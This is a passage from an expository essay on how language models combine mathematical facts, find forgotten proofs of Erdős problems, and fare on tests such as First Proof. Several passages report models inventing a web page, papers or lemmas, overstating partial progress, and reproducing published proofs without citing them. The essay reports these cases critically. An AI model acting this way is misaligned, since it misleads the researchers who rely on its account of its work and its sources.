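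The two-hop question is how many conjugacy classes the symmetry group of the Petersen graph has. If the model can write a chain of thought, it can write down "$S_5$" and then recall that $S_5$ has 7 conjugacy classes, so both steps are ordinary recall. But a model that has to answer immediately must identify $S_5$ and use it to reach 7 without writing it down.

A model's ability to combine facts without writing out the steps matters because nobody asks for a connection that nobody has noticed. For an unexpected theorem to appear in a chain of thought, the model sometimes has to make the connection while computing a single word.

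Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this by training four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 invented pairs of facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included, as an example, a two-hop question such as "Where was Russ's wife born?" and its answer. For the other 243, the models recalled the single facts and could usually answer the two-hop question if they wrote a chain of thought. Without one, they answered no better than chance.

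In other set-ups, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. It did so when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered about 20% of questions correctly when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training. One such pair was that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and that Martin Odersky created Scala. Since the model could answer only about 65% of questions about the second fact alone, it combined very roughly a third of the pairs it could have combined.

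Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. One model correctly answered 97% of questions about a single fact but 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They then added text that joined facts about some of the people. The best mixture raised the score on new two-hop questions about those people to about three-quarters, but no mixture helped with people who hadn't appeared in such text.

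The failure may arise because a model computes its answer in layers, each working on the previous layer's output. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined an eight-layer model. The lower layers correctly identified the middle item (Hay, in the example above). But the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, and for facts that appeared in the training data only individually, they couldn't use the middle item to look up anything further. When the researchers made the model run through the same layers twice, it could combine these facts too.

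Large models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning in the normal way, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. Size and training clearly matter here. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters. Even with both facts in the prompt, the best of them got only about 50% on the simplest two-hop question, where guessing gives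 33%.

A well-known theorem is like one of Greenblatt's facts, because thousands of documents discuss it in many combinations with other results. A lemma that nobody has cited is more like the people whom Karmim and colleagues left out of the joined text. If the pattern carries over to mathematics, models' silent connections are mostly between results that people already use together, while the argument from breadth depends on connections between results that people don't yet use together.

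### Rules inferred from scattered documents

A model can also learn facts in training that no single document states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on sentences that gave the distance between a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. There were about 5,000 sentences for each of five hidden cities, and none of them named the hidden city. Afterwards the model named the right city (Paris, in one case) 56% of the time without a chain of thought, and it could often pick out a typical local food.

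A more mathematical version of the experiment used 19 simple functions under meaningless names. Each training example gave a single input and its output. The model could then write down a definition such as $x+14$ for most of the functions and work backwards from output to input. In a third test, it learned from individual coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have pooled evidence from many documents.

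A likely reason models manage this but fail at two hops is that only the first helps them predict the training documents. Once the weights place City 50337 at Paris, the model predicts every further distance better, so training pushes the weights that way. Linking Russ to Showing doesn't make any of the single-fact documents easier to predict.

This is partly encouraging for mathematics, because hundreds of papers may use the same trick without any of them stating it as a general method, and a model could infer the trick as it inferred the location of Paris. That would recover some of the folklore that Thurston said mathematicians leave out of print. But the model learned from thousands of distances (with some noise added), whereas accurate distances to three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. Treutlein and colleagues didn't try to find the minimum number the model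 needed. They also call the ability unreliable. When the model had to apply one learned function after another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. So this kind of learning should work better for widely used techniques and help little with a result that appears in only one paper.

### From invented facts to theorems

Because these experiments use invented facts, a model can't have read the answer beforehand, and researchers can change one condition, such as whether two facts share a document, while keeping everything else fixed. The experiments can therefore show that an ability exists, or that a particular kind of training fails to produce it. Researchers can't use them to estimate how often a model would combine two theorems, because theorems differ from invented facts in some ways that could make combining them easier and others that could make it harder.

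A model can't deduce an arbitrary fact, such as whom someone married, but it may be able to prove a lemma it can't recall. Poor recall should therefore matter less in mathematics than in trivia, especially for short lemmas.

Joining theorems is harder than joining trivia, though, because mathematical objects often don't have the same name in both documents, as Hay does. For example, one can describe the Petersen graph without mentioning $S_5$, as the graph whose points are the ten pairs chosen from five objects, with a line between any two pairs that have no object in common. A reader of that description still has to see that rearranging the five objects gives symmetries of the graph, and then prove that there are no others. The reader also has to check that the conditions of the two theorems match, which two-hop tests don't measure.

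The training also differs. Balesni and colleagues added their facts to models that were already trained, and warn that such artificial set-ups can produce failures that ordinary training wouldn't. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents that mention related facts together could give models the exposure theirs lacked. Survey articles and textbooks bring related facts together for much of mathematics, but they rarely do so for obscure results or distant fields.

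### Choosing which pairs to try

Two-hop test questions specify which facts to combine. For example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" gives the starting point and both steps, whereas a research problem gives only the starting point. A model could have memorized every relevant theorem and be able to combine any two on request, but still never try the two needed to solve the problem.

The number of possible pairs among $n$ papers is

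$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which for 5 million papers gives the 12.5 trillion mentioned earlier. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair, it would produce 12.5 quadrillion tokens, more than 1,300 times the whole Olmo 3 pool. Ten thousand copies of the model, each trying one pair a minute, would need about 2,400 years. And papers are a coarse unit. If each contains ten usable lemmas, there are a hundred times as many pairs.

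Starting from one open problem makes the search far smaller. Pairing that problem with each of 5 million papers takes 5 million trials, which the same ten thousand copies could finish in a little over eight hours at one minute per trial. A minute is seldom long enough to tell whether a paper helps, and if the proof needs two outside results, the number of trials is again in the trillions. Still, the smaller search is a good reason to expect models to do better on problems someone has posed than at finding connections nobody has asked about.

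Patel's question about the missing discoveries led the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, to propose that models lack a background process that tries random pairings. People sometimes have an idea about something they weren't working on, and Gwern guesses that the brain is constantly testing pairs of memories and bringing the rare interesting result to our attention. A model does nothing between requests, and its weights stay fixed. The proposed remedy is a loop:

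1. Pick two items at random from a store of knowledge.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the good results to the store, where they can form new pairs.

Gwern expects nearly all pairs to be useless, and guesses that the loop might cost up to 20 times as much as the work users request. Restricting the loop to related items might not help, since the most valuable connections may be between things that look unrelated.

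The proposal rests on introspection and an analogy with the brain, not on an experiment. Even twenty times the computing would cover only a tiny fraction of the 12.5 trillion pairs. Models have since proved new theorems when given specific problems, so they evidently don't need to daydream for that. Those results also date part of Goedecke's essay *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, which pointed to the lack of interesting mathematics from models. Goedecke's suggestion that models might only lack ordinary engineering, such as software that prompts them to bring the right knowledge together, holds up better. Mathematics also suits Gwern's critic unusually well, because Lean can reject every false proof, although it can't be used to judge whether a true theorem is worth having.

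A long chain of thought already does some of what Gwern describes. The model can name a technique, work with it for a page, then drop it and try another. What it writes stays in its input, where facts are much easier to combine. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly. The difficult step is therefore recalling the right theorem and writing it down, and the chain of thought behind the unit distance result shows one case of this.

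Teams of agents, which are copies of a model that work in parallel and share notes, can try more pairings. When one agent proves a useful lemma, the others can build on it, much as in the last step of Gwern's loop. But because the copies have the same weights, they will tend to try the same promising candidates first, so ten thousand of them try far fewer than ten thousand times as many different pairings. Giving each agent a different field or paper to start from would reduce the overlap. However, the more systematically a team works through the literature, the less its success depends on any model having noticed a connection, because with enough attempts even a model that is poor at judging which results are related will eventually find the right paper.

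## Forgotten proofs found by models, and how to tell them from new ones

A model's task is easiest when a single paper contains the whole answer, because the model only has to find the paper and recognise that it answers the question. This can still be difficult, since the author may have used different terms from the person asking, written in another language, or been unaware of the question.

### Search by meaning

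A keyword search returns documents that contain the words in the query, so mathematicians have to guess how a result was worded in a paper they haven't seen. They can also follow references from paper to paper. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on a question posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them when he died in 1996. Sawhney eventually found that a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős" had answered it. He and Mark Sellke tell the story in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

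Search by meaning, which the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls semantic retrieval, compares what statements mean instead of how they are worded. Much as Word2Vec does for single words, a neural network converts each statement into a vector, here a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

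$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search engine converts the query into a vector too, and returns the statements with the largest cosines. Two statements can match in this way without sharing a word.

A language model with a search tool can also rephrase the question in the vocabulary of several fields, open the papers it finds, and work out whether one of them implies the answer. Problem 515 in Thomas Bloom's online collection of Erdős's questions is a case where this matters. Let $f$ be an entire function (one that is complex-differentiable everywhere, such as $e^z$) that isn't a polynomial. Is there a path to infinity along which the integral of $|f(z)|^{-\lambda}$ is finite for every $\lambda>0$?

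A 1984 paper settles this without mentioning Erdős or his problem. It studies integrals of $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. The link is that $\lambda\log|f|$ is subharmonic, and

$$e^{-\lambda\log|f(z)|}=|f(z)|^{-\lambda}.$$

Someone searching for Erdős's integral would look for the right-hand side, while the paper is about a more general form of the left-hand side. Where $f(z)=0$, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the link holds only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. GPT-5 found the paper and then helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages showing that it does.

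### The October 2025 searches

Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems in 2023. By the end of October 2025 his website listed 1,105 of them, 685 as open. "Open" means only that the site has no record of a solution. In practice, according to Sawhney and Sellke, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one.

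One evening that October, Sawhney, by then at Columbia University, noticed Problem 339, which he thought looked too approachable to be open. He says in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that he would once have turned to Google, but this time he asked ChatGPT. The problem concerns additive bases. A set of whole numbers is a basis of order $r$ if every large enough number is a sum of at most $r$ of its members. The squares, for example, are a basis of order 4. The problem is whether, for any basis of order $r$, the sums of exactly $r$ different members, such as $30=1+4+9+16$ for the squares, must make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

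Erdős and Ronald Graham asked this question in 1980 in a 100-page paper full of other problems, which roughly 700 later works cite. Checking all of those works for an answer would take a person a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's webpage. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne proved in 2003 that the answer is yes, according to *Problem #339*, a copy of the site's entry.

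Sawhney then worked with Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to try every problem listed as open, using thousands of queries. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution even though the site called the problem open. They found published solutions to ten problems, about 1.5% of the open list, and noteworthy partial results on ten others. (Early reports said eleven, apparently counting Problem 1041, where they corrected a misprint.) They saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

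The solution to Problem 1043 was among the best hidden of the ten. The problem is whether, for every polynomial $f$ with leading coefficient 1, the region of the complex plane where $|f(z)|\le 1$ has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. For $f(z)=z^n$ the region is a disc of radius 1, and every projection has length exactly 2. Christian Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by finding such a region whose projection is longer than 2.386 in every direction. He mentioned it in a 1961 paper, in a brief comment between two theorems. The comment relies on a star-shaped figure from a paper he had written in German two years earlier, and the MathSciNet review overlooked it. GPT-5 found the comment, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

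For Problem 750, GPT-5 also had to supply an easy step that an ordinary search engine couldn't have. The problem asks for a network that can't be coloured with finitely many colours so that neighbours differ, but in which any $m$ points include at least $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)m$ with no lines between them. A 1982 paper gives a partial result about a different property, showing that among any $m$ points, at least $(1-\varepsilon)m$ split into two groups with no lines inside either group. The missing step is that the larger group has at least half of these points, which is more than enough.

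These successes support the weaker claim that models can find complete answers that people have forgotten. They reveal little about how much mathematics a model's weights hold, because GPT-5 was searching the web. They also don't show how many solutions remain hidden, since a search can miss them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a later and much larger effort, suggests that forgotten answers aren't limited to Erdős's problems. Its campaign on Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, found about 140 problems whose answers were already in the literature and about 115 whose answers followed from published results.

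The October result became controversial because of how OpenAI announced it. Sellke had posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote in a post he later deleted that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he didn't know. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

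For Problem 515, GPT-5 had to recognise that a theorem about subharmonic functions answered a question about something else, so some critics were too dismissive. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply "scraped answers off the internet", which is roughly fair to Problem 339 but not to Problem 515. The references were also useful, even though they added no new theorems, because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that were already solved.

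### From density estimation to multi-objective optimisation

Sometimes a mathematician has a theorem and wants to know which other fields have something like it. In August 2025 Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, and four colleagues had an unpublished result about a convex set $K$ of points with $d$ non-negative coordinates (closed and bounded). They had proved that $K$ contains a list $A$ of at most $2^{8d}$ points such that for every $\theta$ in $K$, some $\phi$ in $A$ satisfies

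$$\theta_j\le 32\,\phi_j\quad\text{for every coordinate } j.$$

They called this a ratio cover and wanted it for density estimation, where a statistician uses data to estimate, for example, the proportions in which several known distributions have been mixed.

Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the statement and asked for similar known results. After eight minutes, it replied that a ratio cover is essentially an approximate Pareto set, a concept from multi-objective optimisation. Someone who judges options by several measures at once, such as speed and comfort, might want a short list in which, for every possible option, something is nearly as good on every measure. GPT-5 pointed to a paper from 2000 by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, which Zhivotovskiy says one could at first mistake for a hallucination. On unpacking the paper's proof, however, he found that it gives a ratio cover with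 factor $1+\varepsilon$, whose size grows like

$$\left(\frac{\log R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d-1},$$

where $R$ measures the range of the coordinates. Prompted by this, the authors extended their own theorem to the factor $1+\varepsilon$. For convex sets they obtained a size of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, which doesn't depend on $R$ at all.

This fits Swanson's pattern well, because the same object had different names in two literatures and connecting them led to a new theorem. GPT-5 supplied the connection, and people proved the theorem. But the older paper is seminal in its field, so one would expect this kind of connection from the laboratory experiments.

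### How well theorem search works

Several groups released search engines for theorems in 2026, and their tests are a better guide to how often search succeeds than a collection of successes. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026, *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*) built TheoremSearch, which covers 9.2 million theorems, nearly all from arXiv. A language model describes each theorem in a short "slogan" in plain English without symbols, and the engine compares these slogans with the query. In the paper's test, mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they knew from memory, and each search tool had to find the originals.

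| Search tool | Right theorem in first 20 results | Right paper in first 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | not given |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | not given |
| Google, arXiv pages only | not possible | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | not possible | 2.7% |

With one small embedding model, the success rate rose from 9.0% when the engine compared queries with the original LaTeX to 25.2% when it compared them with slogans. Alexander and colleagues think their engine does especially well on minor lemmas deep inside papers, because Google and chatbots depend heavily on titles and abstracts. The test is small, and its chatbots date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even the best tool missed more than half of the theorems, although the people describing them knew exactly what they were looking for.

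arXiv also opened too late for many forgotten results. The papers that settled Problems 515 and 1043 appeared long before 1991, and a search engine limited to arXiv can find them only if a later paper restates their results. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, address this with an engine that covers 8.07 million statements from textbooks and from 435,000 papers published between 1826 and 2025. Many theorems make no sense alone ("under the assumptions above, $G$ is finite"), so the software traces each statement back to the definitions it needs and writes them in. Ju and colleagues report no accuracy test, but say that an early version found a key result for an AI system that went on to settle an open conjecture. Their papers come from 180 selected journals and make up less than a tenth of the literature that zbMATH indexes.

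Finding a theorem from its description is easier than working out which theorem a proof needs. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Re²Math*. They took proofs from research papers, cut each one off just before the author cited an outside result, and asked models to find a published theorem that would justify the next step. Any suitable theorem counted, even if the author hadn't cited it. The best model succeeded on 7.0% of 200 such gaps. Models often returned real theorems that didn't fit, for instance because their assumptions didn't hold in the proof.

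The 7% is probably lower than a model could achieve in normal use, because Lyu and colleagues gave every model the same fixed search engine and didn't let it browse freely. A model could also prove the missing step itself, but the test gave no credit for that. The result still matters for the argument from breadth, because a model recombining known results starts from a gap in a proof, and nobody can tell it which theorem to look for.

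### A proof that came without its source

Besides overlooking an old proof, readers can mistake one for a new proof. This is easy to do when a model produces the proof without citing its source.

The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan nearly made this mistake with a question about codes that had interested them for years. Given $n$ points, a check is a set of pairs of points, and it detects a group of two or more points if the group contains an odd number of its pairs. They wanted to know how few checks are enough to detect every group.

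Choosing checks at random shows that $n$ are enough. GPT-5 at first answered that about $n$ were also necessary, gave faulty proofs, and invented a web page on which one of the two had supposedly asked the question and received that answer. When they objected, it produced a correct proof that at least $n/2$ checks are necessary (rounded down if $n$ is odd). For even $n$, the argument goes like this:

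1. For each point, let $x_i$ be 1 if the point is in the group and 0 if not. Each check becomes a quadratic polynomial, the sum of $x_ix_j$ over its chosen pairs. This sum is even exactly when the check misses the group.
2. Add the polynomial $x_1+\dots+x_n$, which is even exactly when the group has an even number of points.
3. With $r$ checks, the degrees of these polynomials add up to $2r+1$. If $r<n/2$, this total is less than $n$. The Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result from the 1930s, then implies that the number of groups for which all the polynomials are even is itself even.
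4. The empty group is one of these, so there is at least one more. It has an even number of points and isn't empty, so it has at least two, and every check misses it.

Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that exactly this many checks are enough, which completed the answer. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound as GPT-5's. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the answer and cited Alon's paper, including the theorem number.

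GPT-5 may not have remembered Alon's proof. Its early mistakes, and the weaker bounds it found on other attempts, look more like attempts to work the problem out. Chevalley–Warning is also a natural tool for polynomials of this kind. But Calderon and colleagues found that models often can't recall a stored fact until a chain of thought leads them to it, which could explain the false starts. The case does show that how one asks matters. GPT-5 gave no source when asked to solve the problem, while GPT-5 Pro gave the right one when asked what was known about it.

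### Problems 1089, 333 and 728

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open, and had to decide which of its correct solutions were new. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model may reproduce mathematics from its training text without acknowledging the source.

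Problem 1089 concerns distances between points in $d$-dimensional space. Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number of points that always forces at least $n$ different distances. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart but four can't, so $g_2(2)=4$. Erdős asked whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ settles down to a limit as the dimension grows. Aletheia found that for $n\ge2$ the limit is $1/(n-1)!$, by trapping $g_d(n)$ between two bounds:

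$$\binom{d+1}{n-1}<g_d(n)\le\binom{d+n-1}{n-1}+1.$$

The lower bound comes from the set of all points with $d+1$ coordinates, of which $n-1$ are 1 and the rest are 0. These points lie in a $d$-dimensional slice of space, and the distance between two of them depends only on how many 1s they share, so there are at most $n-1$ distances. The upper bound is a 1983 theorem by Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton. For large $d$, both bounds are close to $d^{\,n-1}/(n-1)!$.

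People checking the solution then found that the first two of these authors had answered the question in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently unaware that Erdős had asked it. (Scientific American credits Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues say that human auditors did.) Aletheia had cited the sequel to the paper that contained the answer. The team found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning that it had copied the remark, and classed the result as an independent rediscovery. They acknowledge that it could still have learned the solution in training, directly or through later papers.

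People announced a solution to Erdős Problem 333 as new before anyone had found the old one. A set $A$ of whole numbers has density zero if the fraction of numbers up to $N$ that belong to $A$ tends to zero as $N$ grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether, for every such $A$, there is a set $B$ such that every member of $A$ is a sum of two members of $B$, and the number of members of $B$ up to $N$ becomes negligible compared with $\sqrt N$. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof from GPT-5.2. Barreto wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously solved an Erdős problem that people hadn't already solved.

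Within hours another user pointed out that the answer was in a 1977 paper by Erdős himself, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In that paper, Erdős and Donald Newman prove that for almost every choice of $n$ numbers up to $N$, any suitable $B$ has at least

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{\log N},\ \frac{\sqrt N}{2}\right)$$

members. If $n$ is about $N^{0.6}$, the chosen numbers are a vanishing share of those up to $N$, but for large $N$ the minimum is $\sqrt N/2$. Joining such choices for a rapidly growing sequence of values of $N$ gives an infinite set of density zero for which no $B$ is small enough, so the answer is no. According to *Problem #333*, a copy of the site's entry, Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked this when they posed the question three years later.

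The DeepMind team made the correction, because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper. Aletheia's answer went through Erdős and Newman's argument without naming them and gave the reference only in its last line. Without that line, the answer would have looked like an original proof. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked users of the site to search the literature more carefully.

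Ten days later, on 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to Problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, produced a version that Lean could check. This time nobody found an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the solution was more or less autonomous and, as far as anyone knew, not in the literature, although people had found similar results proved by similar methods. In a paper with Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and it appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. Problem 728 therefore seems to have produced a new theorem proved with existing methods from the same area, which gives little support to the idea that models succeed by connecting distant fields.

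### Why an unsuccessful search doesn't prove novelty

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a solution is already in print, and a search would find it with probability $s$ if it were. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that it is in print is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

By Quanta Magazine's later count, nine of the 13 problems in the DeepMind survey with meaningful solutions already had one in the literature. This suggests that a problem a model can solve has about a 70% chance of having been solved before. If a search finds 45% of existing solutions, as TheoremSearch did in its test, the chance that one exists is still 56% after the search finds nothing. With a search that finds 90%, it falls to 19%. Repeating the search with another model helps less than it seems to, because models that share training data and search engines will tend to miss the same papers.

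Bloom, Tao and others now post reports of unsuccessful searches on the Erdős site, so that people can see which problems models have looked up. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate", which seems about right. These reports are more convincing when the model looked specifically for earlier work, as the case of the clique-avoiding codes showed, and when the search went beyond journals. Aletheia's counterexample for Problem 397, for example, turned out to match a variant of a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, which someone had posted on a web forum.

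Asking specialists also helps. As Feng and colleagues searched the literature and consulted outside experts, the number of solutions they considered new fell from nine to five. Quanta Magazine later put it at four. Feng and colleagues describe checking for earlier work and for misread questions as the longest and hardest part of the project. They still think it highly plausible that people had already found all the remaining solutions but never published them because they seemed unimportant, a possibility that no literature search could rule out.

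People also rediscover published results. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers classified the reasons for 14,839 withdrawals from arXiv, and 357 were of papers that their authors called not novel. That is a tiny number for a server with more than two million papers, though authors who never notice the overlap don't withdraw anything. Feng and colleagues think models rediscover results more often than people do, partly because the problems models have solved are so easy that a human solution would have attracted no attention. Tao made the related point, in comments reported by The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, that a problem open for fifty years may be one that hardly anyone tried.

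A model's chain of thought can show that it looked up a solution, but not that it had learned one in training. Anyone can search the training text of an open model such as Olmo 3 for the earlier proof, and companies could do the same privately for stronger models. Failing to find the proof would be better evidence of independent work than a chain of thought with no sign of a lookup, though a search could still miss a paraphrase. Researchers can also avoid much of the difficulty by testing models on problems with no published solution.

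A Lean check can't show that a theorem is new. Nor can its absence from Mathlib, Lean's main library, though some people use that as a test. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that this test counts trivial statements as new when nobody has bothered to add them, and misses theorems that are in ordinary papers. Mathlib has a little over 400,000 definitions and theorems, while Kurgan and colleagues extracted 11.7 million statements from mathematics papers on arXiv alone. *Beyond Correctness* describes a system that translates a paper's statements into Lean and then assesses whether they are new, but any such system can only compare a theorem with the literature it can search.

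### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians who rediscover a theorem in good faith normally acknowledge the earlier proof once they hear of it. DeepMind's team did this with its rediscoveries and claimed no novelty for them. The disagreement is about proofs that closely follow a source without citing it. First Proof is a test in which mathematicians give models research problems. In its second round, human judges found that models had several times translated a published proof line by line, keeping even its terminology and notation. *Beyond Correctness* reports that a human reviewer would have flagged this as plagiarism.

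An editor can ask a human author what they had read and when. A model's answer is unreliable, because it may have no record of where it learned something. Feng and colleagues conclude that people should always write the papers, even when the AI's mathematics is entirely correct, because only people can take responsibility for attributing ideas properly. This assigns responsibility but doesn't make the sources easier to find, even for experienced researchers like Guruswami and Gopalan, who had worked on their question for years.

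Mathematicians also disagree over who deserves credit when a proof is new. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* credits the people who posed the question and the mathematicians who understand, check and develop the argument. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to the Erdős site, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas weren't his. Neither position covers credit for the mathematicians whose methods the model learned in training. A citation is enough when a proof follows one identifiable paper, but there may be no single paper to cite when a model has picked up a technique from hundreds of them, as the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues suggest it can.

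## Tests on problems whose answers had not been published

In several tests, mathematicians write down problems they have already solved, keep the solutions private, and see whether models can solve them. This is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of a test problem's answer in a model's training text or search results. If nobody has published the answer, a model can't have copied it, and there is no old proof for anyone to overlook.

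Tests on problems with unpublished answers can rule out retrieval of a finished proof. A model can still use any published method, including theorems that come close to settling the problem, so its success may still depend heavily on the literature.

### First Proof's first round

In February 2026 a group of eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research, under the name First Proof. Most were lemmas for larger papers, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that models had become so good at searching the literature that it was hard to tell whether they had solved a problem or found its answer. The mathematicians posted their answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

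They had first tried roughly 20 questions on public models, with data sharing turned off. They kept a question only if no model had found an existing answer they didn't know about. This filter makes sense in a test of problem-solving, but it removes the questions on which broad knowledge of the literature would help most.

The best public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, proved only two of the ten problems in the group's own trials, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outsiders who built teams of models solved one more. OpenAI's unreleased model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Together, the two companies' systems solved eight at least partly. Google reported no human intervention, but OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested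 retrying strategies that had looked promising, according to a statement quoted in Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*.

The authors' comments on individual answers are more informative than the totals. Question 10, from Tamara Kolda, asked for an efficient way to solve a system of equations arising from a large table of data with missing entries. A model's method was faster than Kolda's because it used an idea that Kolda hadn't known but found obvious in hindsight. The full answer hadn't been published, but Kolda later searched for the main idea and found it in a 2016 preprint, which the model hadn't cited.

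For Question 1 of First Proof, a model simply quoted a note on Martin Hairer's homepage and claimed that it contained a detailed proof, but the note had only a short sketch. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that First Proof's solutions were never posted online. This is nearly right, but Hairer's sketch shows how easily part of an answer can become public.

Published results also misled models. On Question 3, about a family of polynomials, models often switched to better-known polynomials for which the problem was already solved. On Question 2, some attempts dropped a condition, which left an easier problem with a well-known solution. On Question 5, the best proofs followed an earlier paper's outline, but other runs cited lemmas that didn't exist, and one invented an entire paper. Scientific American adds that models cited real theorems as if they were stronger than they are, or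 buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A reader would need to know the cited theorem well, or look it up, to notice that it had been overstated.

### What the second round's problems required

First Proof ran the second round itself, so it could be nearly certain that nobody helped the models. It tested four systems on ten new problems, and two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and check the results. ProofCouncil and a UCLA system were both built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

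*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil solved six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system five each, and Momus one. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from answering a problem that its main model solved on its own, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best result at "six or seven".

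The people who contributed the problems had to state in advance what was new in their solutions, so readers can compare the results with how much each human solution depended on the literature.

| Problem | What the human solution needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2: paper Möbius bands | adapting the proof in one published paper | 3 of 4 |
| 7: a space built from matchings | understanding a brand-new definition | 4 of 4 |
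| 6: lattices built from trees | a largely new argument, with little literature to use | 2 of 3 |
| 5: a heat equation with random noise | methods from two specialities | 1 of 4 |
| 3: weighted sums of random events | a link to a conjecture about sums of subsets | 1 of 4, without the link |
| 4: maps that don't increase area | a new way to tell two similar problems apart | 0 of 4 |

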